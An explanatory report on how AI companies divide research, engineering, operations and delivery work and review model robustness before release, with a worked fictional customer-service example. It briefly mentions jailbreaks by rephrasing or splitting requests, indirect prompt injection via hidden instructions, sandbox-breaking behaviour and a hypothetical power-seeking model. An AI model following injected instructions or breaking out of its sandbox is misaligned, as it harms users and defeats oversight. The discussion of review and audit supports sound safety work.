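# How AI companies organise development and review a model's robustness before release

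## How a model gets from research to users, and what robustness means

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code and operate other software, usually divide the work. Researchers train the model, engineers build products on it, operations staff run it, and delivery staff adapt it to particular customers' work. Boards and committees oversee these groups, and some can stop a release while others can only comment. Before a given group of people may use a model, the company must complete a pre-deployment review of the model and its safeguards, which are the filters, access limits and monitoring that reduce harm from its use. Much of this review concerns robustness, which is how well a model keeps performing and behaving as required when inputs, users or surroundings differ from those present during development, or when someone attacks it.

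### From training data to a customer's service desk

A customer-service agent is a program that reads a customer's message, looks up the order and can then issue a refund or change a booking. Its core is a language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, developers start building such a model by collecting, cleaning and filtering a vast amount of text and other material. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has broad general knowledge but has not been trained for a particular job.

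In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, from checking whether the answer is correct. They alternate training and testing until the model meets their specification.

Engineers then connect the model to a chat window, the order database, filters that block harmful text, and scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and use tools. The finished system runs on servers, and people reach it through an app or an API, an interface that other companies' programs can call. The company's own staff may also use the system for real work before a public release, or without one. This is called internal deployment.

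The last step is to adapt the model to a customer's work. An airline's refund rules differ from a shoe shop's, so someone has to write them into the agent's instructions, connect the right databases and decide when a person takes over. A company can do this without having trained a model itself, by running its service chatbot on another company's model.

Research groups choose the data and training methods and produce the model. Engineering groups build the training software and, later, the product. Operations groups keep the service running, monitor it in use and respond when it breaks. Delivery groups deploy the product for a customer and report back what goes wrong. Companies draw the boundaries between these groups differently, as the next section describes. The stages also overlap, because developers gather feedback after release and keep updating the system, often with more training.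 A sound review of one version may therefore be of little use for judging the version customers are using two months later.

### The model and the product as shipped

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT as examples. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Testing a model alone therefore leaves most of the system unexamined.

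A company can also release one model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards affect what users can get Fable to produce as much as the model does.

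A product can get worse while its model stays as it was. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks about poorer answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and adds that the API was not affected. The details are in The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*:

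- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how much working-out the model does before it answers, in order to shorten waiting times. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users noticed anyway.
- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have deleted old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A coding error deleted it at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its own earlier choices. The company's reviews missed the error.
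- On April 16 it added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in quality.

Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?* quotes a post from an Anthropic-affiliated account that said "the models themselves didn't regress." Someone testing the model on its own throughout those weeks would have found nothing wrong. Part of Anthropic's fix was to have more employees use the exact public build instead of internal test versions.

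### What happens when a committee objects

To work out which body decides whether the product is ready, it is more useful to ask what happens when a body's members object than to rely on its name.

| Body | What its members do | If they object to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Give opinions | The company is free to go ahead |
| Steering committee | As managers from several departments, set priorities, allocate resources and settle disputes | The project may lose staff, computing time or its place in the schedule, but the release does not formally need their consent |
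| Approving body | Give or withhold the consent that a release requires | The release does not go ahead |
| Oversight body | Supervise the approving body | They may be able to stop or delay the release, if the company has given them that power |

Google has both an approving body and an advisory one. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The company's AGI Futures Council is advisory by the test above, because it offers perspectives and recommendations on the long-term development of artificial general intelligence, although its members include senior managers and members of the parent company's board of directors.

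OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the company's arrangement in early 2025. A Safety Advisory Group with members from several departments assessed risks and safeguards, but it could only make recommendations to the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. This power was close to a veto because the delay had no time limit.

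Steering committees appear in neither company's account, perhaps because they handle budgets and schedules. But they can shape a review a good deal. For example, a committee can influence a release without voting on it by refusing to give the testers two more weeks.

### Four questions about robustness

Official definitions make finer distinctions than everyday speech. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, defines robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST also expects a robust system to keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings. The document defines reliability separately, as working without failure for a given time under given conditions, and covers attacks mostly under security and resilience. A review before release has to deal with all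 of these, and it helps to treat them as four separate questions.

**Does the model cope with changed conditions?** A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) explains that such shifts can arise unintentionally, through changes in the surroundings, in data collection or in user behaviour. A service agent might encounter a new product line or a database that has started to time out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80 percent of its tasks normally and 76 percent when its tools malfunction scores 0.95. Because the score is a ratio,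 an agent that performs equally poorly in both conditions scores 1.

To measure consistency, a tester repeats each task under the same conditions. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues took the share of successful runs, *p*, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. For example, two agents can both be 80 percent accurate on ten tasks, one by always completing eight and never completing the other two, and the other by completing each task on four tries out of five. The first agent scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. The first agent's owner can send the two kinds of request it always fails to human staff, but the second agent's owner cannot tell which conversation will go wrong.

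**Does it withstand attack?** An attacker looks for the input a model handles worst, so performance on ordinary requests is weak evidence of resistance to attack. Attacks have become harder to carry out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Someone other than the user can also divert an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, so a good score on their measures is not evidence of resistance to them.

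**Do the safeguards around a model hold?** Google distinguishes training that makes the model itself behave better from measures outside it, such as safety filters. These outside measures can fail even when the model works perfectly, either by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a legitimate one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and that a different Claude model then answers instead. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor. That drop alone could mean that the filter is more precise or that it is weaker. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but confirming that requires testing the filter with attacks.

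A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of them a simulated airline service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They repeated each task five times, and in separate runs they made tools fail, altered data formats and reworded the instructions. Most models came close to the maximum score when tools failed or formats changed, but were only modestly consistent when the task was repeated unchanged. Rewording also caused problems, much more for some models than for others. An agent might therefore cope with a broken database connection but fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of the test's original "cancel my subscription".

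Accuracy does not reveal the problem either. Princeton's public results table, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists one agent with 78.5 percent accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.50, and another with 32.1 percent accuracy and a consistency of 0.69. Much of the second agent's consistency must come from failing the same tasks every time. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so small differences between agents mean little, but the gap between these two is not small.

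### The example company

The calculations in later sections concern one fictional company. It sells retailers and airlines a customer-service agent that handles 10 million conversations a month. The agent acts on its own, and no employee checks a refund before it is issued. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this autonomy should raise the standard, since an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as a person's assistant but unacceptable working alone.

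A serious failure, for this company, is a conversation in which the agent does one of the following:

- pays out or charges a substantially wrong amount;
- changes an order or account without authority;
- skips an identity check and exposes a customer's data;
- lets a customer talk it out of a rule that protects money or personal data.

The list follows the four constraints that Rabanser and colleagues checked on the airline tasks, where wrong amounts were the most common violation.

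The company wants at most one serious failure per 100,000 conversations. At about 10 million conversations a month, that still allows about 100 serious failures. Even an agent that avoided serious failure in 99.9 percent of conversations would have about 10,000 a month, 100 times the limit.

The target counts failures without weighing their severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A hundred wrong refunds would meet the target, and so would a hundred leaked customer records. The target is also a monthly average, which can hide failures that happen close together. Ten million conversations a month is roughly 14,000 an hour. If a faulty update like Claude Code's caused a serious failure in one conversation in a hundred, the company would use up its monthly allowance in about 43 minutes.

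Failures this rare are hard to detect in advance. If the agent had one serious failure per 10,000 conversations, ten times the target rate, a trial of 1,000 conversations would still have about a 90 percent chance of showing none. The section on testing in ordinary use discusses how many conversations a trial would need.

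## Dividing the work among research, engineering, operations and delivery

When an airline's AI customer-service agent issues a wrong refund, any of the groups that build and run it may have caused the error. Researchers may have trained the model on too few similar cases, or an engineer may have connected the wrong database field. Operations staff may have switched the model to a cheaper setting. A delivery engineer may have left an exception out of the refund rules. The group that causes a fault often cannot see it, so a review depends heavily on what each group tells the next.

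### What each group can cause and notice

Companies rarely publish how they reward these groups, so the second column of this table is an inference from the work they do.

| Group | Usual rewards | What it hands over | Faults it can cause | Faults it can notice early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Higher test scores, new abilities | A trained model and its test results | Poor handling of inputs missing from the training data; behaviour that changes between versions | Falling scores on tests it already runs |
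| Engineering | Features finished on time, fast software | A complete build, with instructions, filters and tools | Lost context, wrong data formats, permissions that are too broad | Crashes and tool failures in trials |
| Operations | Uptime, short waits, low cost | A running service with logs and alarms | Poorer answers after a change of settings or hardware | Sudden changes in traffic or error rates |
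| Delivery | New customers, systems in use, revenue | An agent adapted to one customer | Wrong or missing rules, access to data the agent does not need | Requests and working habits that nobody put in the tests |

Researchers can raise a model's average score and still make one customer's agent worse. Suppose a new model completes 92 percent of test tasks and the old one completed 90. If the new model misreads one airline's rule about missed connections, the researchers will see only the higher score unless their test includes that rule. Once someone reports the fault, the researchers are best able to explain it because they can examine the training data and retrain the model.

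Engineers decide what the model sees and can do. The Claude Code error that kept deleting old reasoning was in the engineering layer. Engineers can also contain faults that other groups cause. If the payment software rejects any refund larger than the original payment, a customer who persuades the agent to refund double gets nothing extra.

Operations staff can see immediately from their figures when a change shortens waiting times, but a loss of quality may take weeks to appear, in complaints that go to someone else. Anthropic's decision to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 was a trade between speed and quality, whichever team made it. The section on approving each stage of release covers faults in serving a model to users.

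### Engineers inside the customer's organisation

To adapt an agent to a customer, delivery staff need to know some things that are not in any manual. For example, an airline's staff might always waive the change fee after a death in the family, although the written policy does not mention it.

This is one reason to place engineers inside customers' organisations. OpenAI calls them forward deployed engineers. OpenAI (2026) says a typical project starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The engineers then work with the customer's managers and operating teams to choose a few workflows. For these workflows, the engineers design, build, test and deploy a system that connects OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. The same engineers therefore build and test the system, and OpenAI mentions no separate check before the customer starts using it.

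In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate companies for this work. OpenAI majority-owns and controls the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it announced on May 11. The company has 19 partners (investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators) and started with more than $4 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, to bring in about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

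A week earlier Anthropic and the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs had announced a services company for mid-sized businesses. Fortune (2026) put its committed capital at about $1.5 billion. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), the company has its own engineering team. Anthropic's Applied AI engineers work with that team to find uses for Claude, build custom systems and support customers over the long term. Quartz (2026) adds that the company works directly with Anthropic's research and product staff.

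These arrangements give researchers a closer view of real use, but they also split the work between companies. When a retailer's agent built this way leaks an address, the cause may be Anthropic's model, the services firm's software or the retailer's database. The three organisations need to agree beforehand who keeps the logs and who may switch the agent off.

The investors who fund delivery have a financial reason to favour speed. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) explains that AI labs often make deals with private equity firms so that the companies these firms own come to depend on the labs' models and later grow into large customers. The investment and consulting partners in OpenAI's venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and the first customers of Anthropic's venture include companies that its backers own. An investor with a stake in both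 the supplier and the customer gains twice from a quick deployment, but it also shares the customer's loss if the agent fails, which somewhat limits its interest in speed.

In an advertisement for one of these engineering posts in London, OpenAI asks applicants to "spot risks early and adjust without slowing down". An advertisement is slight evidence of how people behave at work, but this wording makes little allowance for risks that should slow the work down. Delivery staff need to be able to call someone who can postpone a launch without losing a bonus for doing so.

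Other customers benefit from what delivery engineers learn only if it feeds back into the product. OpenAI's *Platform Engineering Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes a platform team whose members join the groups assigned to particular customers and help turn their work into repeatable patterns and products. This can spread good fixes quickly, but it can spread bad assumptions just as quickly. For example, a refund routine that works for a shoe shop may fail at an airline, where one booking can cover four passengers and three flights.

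Adaptation also multiplies the number of products to test. If the example company had 200 customers, each with its own rules and databases, one model update would change 200 products. Even if the new model had passed research's tests, delivery would still need to check all 200 products or a sample of them.

### What studies have found at the handovers

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) examines how Microsoft teams built machine learning into products such as search, speech recognition and translation. The researchers interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior roles, and then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists, of whom 551 replied.

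"Software Engineering for Machine Learning: A Case Study" divides the work into nine stages: setting the model's requirements, collecting data, cleaning it, labelling it, choosing the features the model will use, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Evaluation or monitoring can send the work back to any earlier stage. For example, engineers who discover a large distribution shift may have to collect more representative data and repeat the later stages. A company that doesn't plan for this may have nobody available to redo the earlier work.

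Respondents at every level of experience complained most often about data. Complaints about changing, evaluating and deploying models ranked 15th among the least experienced respondents but 4th among the most experienced. Amershi and colleagues think this is probably because experienced staff get the harder tasks. If a new team doesn't complain about evaluation, that is therefore poor evidence that evaluation is going well.

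The most important finding for dividing the work is that learned models in the same system are entangled. Software companies usually give separate components to separate teams, which communicate through fixed interfaces. But when a system contains several learned models, changing one alters how well the others work, even if their code is separate. Improving one part can lower the quality of the whole system because the rest was tuned to the old version.

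One of their examples is out of date. They wrote that nobody could yet add a pizza-ordering model to a model of English and expect the two to work together, but a single language model can now take the order in English or French. However, a model and its instructions, filters and tools depend on each other in a similar way. A new model that takes instructions more literally may start refusing refunds because of a loosely worded rule, even though nobody has changed the rule.

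Some Microsoft teams handled part of this by tagging each model with its version and training data, and each dataset with its origin and the code that extracted it. Several engineers also recommended keeping machine-learning code and other software in shared repositories and coordinating their development schedules. The study does not establish how much such habits help. Teams whose practices were more defined, documented, automated and measured rated themselves as more effective, with correlations of about 0.50 to 0.76, but the same people rated both the practices and the effectiveness, and all of them worked at one company.

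Nahar, Lewis and two co-authors covered a wider range of employers in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021). They interviewed 45 people in 28 organisations, only six of which were big technology companies, and compared the answers with earlier research. Most of the collaboration problems arose in agreeing requirements, obtaining training data, and integrating the model with the product.

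Thirteen of the organisations built a model first and then a product around it. Another 13 started with the product, and two developed both in parallel. Model teams seldom received requirements beyond accuracy and data security, and product teams sometimes promised results that no model could deliver. One interviewee recalled a project manager who wanted to claim that the system had no false positives.

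Responsibility for running the model varied too. In 18 organisations the model team deployed its own model, usually as an API for the product team. In four the model team handed over code or model files, and in five a single team did everything. One startup had a separate deployment team. Data scientists who had to deploy models often wanted engineering help, and some engineers who received models knew too little about them to integrate them properly.

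Several of the failures that Nahar and Lewis describe bear directly on robustness:

- Models did well on the data a team had received and then badly in production, where the data differed. The model team often had no information about production data with which to check.
- Model and product teams at one organisation had different assumptions about the inputs. They found this out late, after much back and forth.
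- Some model teams considered their job finished once they had delivered a model tested for accuracy, while product teams in several organisations had no plan for testing the whole system. Some companies gave the task to a quality department with no experience of machine learning.
- Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how the system behaved in use. Where they did, the model team could not always see it.

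Even the word "performance" caused confusion, since data scientists often used it to mean accuracy and many engineers used it to mean response time. An engineer who read that performance had not changed could therefore conclude that response time was stable when the data scientist had never measured it.

The counts cover only these 28 organisations and do not show how common each problem is elsewhere. The researchers interviewed few managers and no customers, and in several organisations they spoke to only one person. Both studies also predate the current practice of building products on general language models. In 2021 the model team usually worked in the same company or under contract to it, whereas a company that builds on another company's model today may have no one to ask about the training data.

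*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners in that position, who build products on existing models by writing prompts and integrating the models into software. They included four designers and two people who worked in marketing, as well as engineers, data scientists and researchers. Evaluation has thus spread to people who cannot retrain the model when they find a fault. They can only change the instructions, add a safeguard or ask the supplier for help. None of these three studies covers the handovers inside a company that trains today's leading models.

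### Dividing by function, by product or both

A company can divide the work by function, with all researchers in one group and all engineers in another. Specialists can learn from each other and keep common standards, and one improved model benefits every product. The drawback is more handovers. Research certifies the model and engineering certifies the software around it, but each may assume that the other has tested the model and software together, a problem reported in Nahar and Lewis's interviews.

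A company can divide the work by product, so that one team contains everyone needed for, say, the airline agent. A complaint can then reach the person able to fix it the same afternoon. But separate product teams duplicate work and drift towards different standards, and information can fail to pass between them. The airline team may repair a flaw in its identity check without telling the retail team, which copied the same code a year ago.

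People on the same team do not always share information. Nahar and Lewis describe an eight-person team, building a health product, where the only data scientist felt somewhat isolated. They found that every kind of team had data scientists who worked alone until it was time to integrate the model.

A matrix organisation combines functional and product teams. Each person answers to a functional manager, who looks after standards and skills, and to a product manager, who looks after the result. OpenAI's platform engineers are in a similar position when they join a customer's group while still belonging to their own team. The arrangement can keep expertise together and still put it where the product needs it, but it fails when the two managers disagree. If the product manager wants a release on Friday and the functional manager wants another week of tests, an engineer will tend to obey whichever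 manager decides promotions. The company can reduce the problem by settling in advance which manager sets the release date and which can refuse an unfinished build.

Neither of the older studies measured whether one arrangement leads to fewer failures, and Nahar and Lewis found no clear pattern across whole organisations. The choice therefore depends mostly on what a company sells. The example company has one agent and many customers, so dividing by function makes sense because every customer relies on the same model and payment software. It should add a release owner for each version, who follows that version through all four groups and handles no other version at the same time.

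### How the leading companies divide the work

At the top level, OpenAI is organised largely by function. Shao reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (November 13, 2026) that the main research team answers to Chief Research Officer Mark Chen and the Applied organisation to President Greg Brockman. The compute organisation, which provides the computing power for training and deployment, also reports to Brockman, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026). Brockman can therefore settle disputes between products and operations, but disputes between research and products presumably go to the chief executive, Sam Altman.

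Below that level, OpenAI divides the work by product and type of customer. *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the company began combining ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the developer API in one core product team. Enterprise and consumer products each got their own head. In July the company also merged safety and research under one vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The next section covers that merger.

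When OpenAI ended its robotics team, it moved from dividing work by product to dividing it by function. It sent the robotics researchers to the main research team, and the applied robotics and hardware staff to Applied. The company told Shao that general models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved directly usable for robotics, which weakened the case for a separate team. Robotics can now benefit from every improvement to the general model, but the people who see a robot fail and the people who can retrain the model work under different executives.

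In April 2023, Google merged the Brain team of Google Research with DeepMind, until then a separate laboratory within the same parent company, to form Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. In October 2024, it moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, which put the team in the same organisation as the researchers who train the app's model. Teams working on Search and other Google products still get the model from a different part of the company.

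Meta divided its Superintelligence Labs into four groups in August 2025, under its AI chief Alexandr Wang. TBD Lab trains the largest models, FAIR does longer-term research, a third group handles products and applied research, and a fourth handles infrastructure. None of them is a delivery group in the sense used here, perhaps because Meta puts its models mainly into its own apps.

Less is public about Anthropic's reporting lines. Its research staff, product staff and Applied AI engineers appear as separate groups in descriptions of the new services company, which suggests that Anthropic divides work by function.

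Any description of how a company divides this work can go out of date within months. In May, Mint's *OpenAI gives Greg Brockman more control in massive shake-up* named Denise Dresser as one of three executives taking charge of OpenAI's business operations. By the autumn, India TV listed her among several senior leaders who had left or become advisers. Public accounts also concentrate on leaders and rarely reveal who accepts a model from research on behalf of the product teams, what record comes with it, or whether anyone's pay depends on faults found later.

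### Who signs each handover in the example company

*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documenting the whole system and each of its parts in terms that every role understands, with the responsible owners approving the documents and keeping them up to date. The list below applies this to the example company, whose research group adapts a language model to customer service. At each handover, one person signs for the record's contents and another signs to accept it. A release still needs the approving body's consent.

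| Handover | Who signs | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to research and engineering | Head of delivery; heads of research and engineering accept | Tasks, customers' rules, expected kinds of input, excluded uses, and the limit of one serious failure per 100,000 conversations |
| Data to research | Owner of the conversation data; head of research accepts | Origin and dates, the code that extracted the data, which customers it covers, known gaps |
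| Model to engineering | Head of research; head of engineering accepts | Model version, data used, scores for each type of customer, known failures, settings used in the tests |
| Build to operations | Head of engineering; head of operations accepts | Exact model, instructions, filters, tools and permissions; tests of the whole; steps for returning to the previous version |
| Service to delivery | Head of operations; head of delivery accepts | Version in use, known limits, what operations monitors, who answers at night |
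| Adapted agent to the customer | Delivery lead; a named manager at the customer accepts | The customer's rules and exceptions, data access, tests on its own cases, when a person takes over |
| Faults back to research and engineering | Heads of delivery and operations; the head of the group that will fix the fault accepts | The conversation with personal data removed, the exact version, the conditions, a date for the fix |

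The release owner checks that the version named in each record is the one the next group received. If anyone changes the model, the instructions, a filter or a setting after a group has signed, the signature no longer counts and the affected groups have to sign again. This can take ten minutes for a small change if the tests run automatically. Responsibility for signing is attached to a job rather than a named person, and each job has a deputy, so someone is still responsible for fixing faults when a person resigns.

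An airline, for example, might account for 400,000 of the company's 10 million monthly conversations. About 2 percent of the airline's conversations, or 8,000, concern refunds for journeys with several flights. The delivery engineer has adapted a refund routine from a retailer, and in 1 percent of these refund conversations it refunds the whole booking when the passenger has cancelled only one flight. The resulting 80 serious failures a month amount to one per 5,000 of the airline's conversations, which is 20 times the limit. They also use up most of the roughly 100 failures a month that the company allows across all its customers.

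The research team could not have found this fault by testing on retail orders, and the operations team would see only refunds that went through without an error message. The best chance of catching it is at the handover to the airline. If the record lists the kinds of booking the delivery engineer tested, the airline's manager can see that journeys with several flights were not included and refuse to sign.

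## Where to place the people who test the model

In the example company, each group signs off on its own work, and most of the people who sign want the release to go ahead. The company also has to decide who tests the agent as a whole and whom they report to. It can place the testers inside the development team, in a central safety team that serves every development team, or in a separate function that reports to the chief executive or the board.

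### Close to the builders or apart from them

The entries in this table are judgements about how such teams usually work.

| | Inside the development team | Central safety team | Separate function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Deep, including why the builders made each choice | Good, and broader across products | Limited to what documents, interviews and access rights reveal |
| Speed | Hours | Days, longer if several builds arrive together | Weeks |
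| Independence | Low, with the same manager and deadline as the builders | Depends on whom the team's head reports to | High on paper |
| Chance that a warning is acted on | High for a quick repair, low if the repair would delay the launch | Depends on the head's standing | High if the board listens, but the warning may come after release |

An embedded tester who finds a small fault, such as a wrong date format, can often get an engineer to fix it within hours. But if the tester finds that insistent customers can persuade the agent to exceed its refund limit, and the repair would take three weeks, the manager who would have to postpone the launch also writes the tester's appraisal. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it as well. They have strong incentives to release quickly, so they may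 play down worrying results without noticing.

Embedded testers also tend to share the builders' assumptions. If everyone on the team assumes customers quote the right order number, nobody will write a test in which a customer quotes the number from last year's order.

A central team can keep its test questions from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to them. Schuett mentions that some companies have a separate team run such tests before release. A central team may also have seen another airline's agent mishandle journeys with several flights, and can add that case to everyone's tests. But a central team that also builds the filters it tests is judging its own product, even if it is separate from the model's developers.

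A separate testing team can report to someone above the manager whose launch is at stake. But it knows less about the model than the builders do, and they may be its main source of information.

### The three lines of defence

Many companies combine these placements through the three lines of defence, a framework that divides risk work among people who run an activity, people who set standards and challenge the first group, and auditors who check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the Institute of Internal Auditors' version of the framework to AI companies. The last column below extends Schuett's mapping to the example company.

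| Line | Task | In an AI company, according to Schuett | In the example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Provide the product and manage its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products | The four groups and their embedded testers |
| Second | Advise the first line, monitor it and challenge it | Risk management, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process | A central test group with its own secret tests |
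| Third | Give the board independent assurance about the other two | Internal audit | One auditor, helped by outside specialists |

The first two lines belong to management, while the third reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Non-executive board members work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. In his later paper, Schuett says they should receive two separate reports, one from the chief risk officer on how large the risk is and one from the head of internal audit on how far the board can trust that figure. In the example company, the test group might report one serious failure per 150,000 conversations, well within the limit. The auditor might add that the trial contained no journeys with several flights.

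An AI company's safety team is harder to place. Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Safety researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are also doing first-line work. Having 100 safety staff therefore doesn't show that a company has anyone who challenges the people building the model.

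The model has drawn several objections, which Schuett collects from earlier studies of banks and other companies:

- First-line staff have often gained more from profits than from reducing risk.
- Second-line staff can be too close to the people they challenge, or lack the skill to challenge them.
- The second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and may not realise this.
- Internal audit often arrives too late, or sides with management.
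- Extra layers cost time and money, and can leave everyone assuming that someone else is in charge.

Schuett replies that most of these faults come from how companies set the model up and whom they appoint. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, since a defender can blame any failure on poor implementation. He also found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, although 75 percent of the 14,518 internal auditors surveyed across 166 countries in 2015 said their organisation used it. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better, though one of the studies he cites relied on responses from only 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, which may not reflect the actual change in risk.

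The case for the three lines at an AI company therefore rests mostly on reasoning. The strongest argument is that someone has to look for gaps between teams, such as a test that each team assumes the other has run.

### What internal audit can check

When Schuett wrote, none of the leading AI developers appeared to have an internal audit unit for AI risks, although large technology companies had audit departments for other purposes.

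He suggests several ways such a unit could scrutinise model testing. It could examine how the company chose its tests, since a dangerous ability that nobody tests for will not appear in the results. It could try to predict later results from early ones, to learn how well the tests generalise. Auditors could also sit in on discussions of the results and question convenient interpretations. If a company has promised to pause when its safeguards are inadequate, they could check whether staff applied that rule seriously, because a pause is expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

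Auditors can also receive complaints. In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor could take the case to the board while keeping sensitive details inside the company.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides possible audits into three levels. Model-level audits check the tests and safeguards of a particular model. They give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. System-level audits cover access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who may approve a release, how staff can escalate a concern and who can override a control.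 Governance-level audits cost the least and stay valid longest, because the rules about who decides change less often than models.

Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases at once, mostly after they had happened. They favour auditing different subjects at different frequencies, using a mixed team in which a head of audit employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The in-house head can see secret material that the company would hesitate to send to an outside firm. For the most sensitive information, the company can limit how long auditors have access or let them inspect it only in a closed environment.

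An audit of governance can be useful without any tests of the model. Suppose 20 of the example company's 200 customers have an adaptation record that doesn't list the kinds of booking tested, the gap that let the faulty airline refunds through. An auditor who picks 20 of the 200 records at random has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one incomplete record, which is enough to prompt a check of the other 180. The auditor needs to know what a complete record looks like, but not how the model works.

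Auditors add friction, and senior managers can find informal ways to influence them. Few people know both auditing and AI, so Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies another reason to try. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they handle systemic risk adequately. Companies may choose who does it. At the end of 2025, the researchers saw little evidence that outside assurance had become part of how AI companies govern themselves.

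### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold, and their regulators have long had to ask who should check them. In the United States, the main answer was the Federal Reserve's letter *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence.

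The full guidance explained what each condition required. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and it appears in the agency's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

- For the right incentives, validators should not have built the model, should not use it and should have no stake in the verdict. Their pay and appraisals should depend on the quality of their validation.
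- For competence, they need technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model.
- For influence, they need explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings higher, and a superior with enough standing to get problems fixed.

Under the guidance, developers could do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work. Separate reporting lines could support independence, but supervisors were to judge it by actions and outcomes. One sign that validators had influence was a record of cases in which their work had led a bank to change a model or its use. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly until the deficiencies were resolved.

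The FDIC text also explained that complaints from users are a poor substitute for validation because users seldom challenge an error that benefits them. For instance, a shop manager whose bonus depends on low refund costs may never report that the agent refuses too many valid claims.

On April 17, 2026, three US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the text in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Effective challenge remains part of the guidance, and the people who provide it still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to bring about changes. But the new text gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the bank's organisational structure. An urgent business need may also justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank sets suitable limits or monitors the model more closely.

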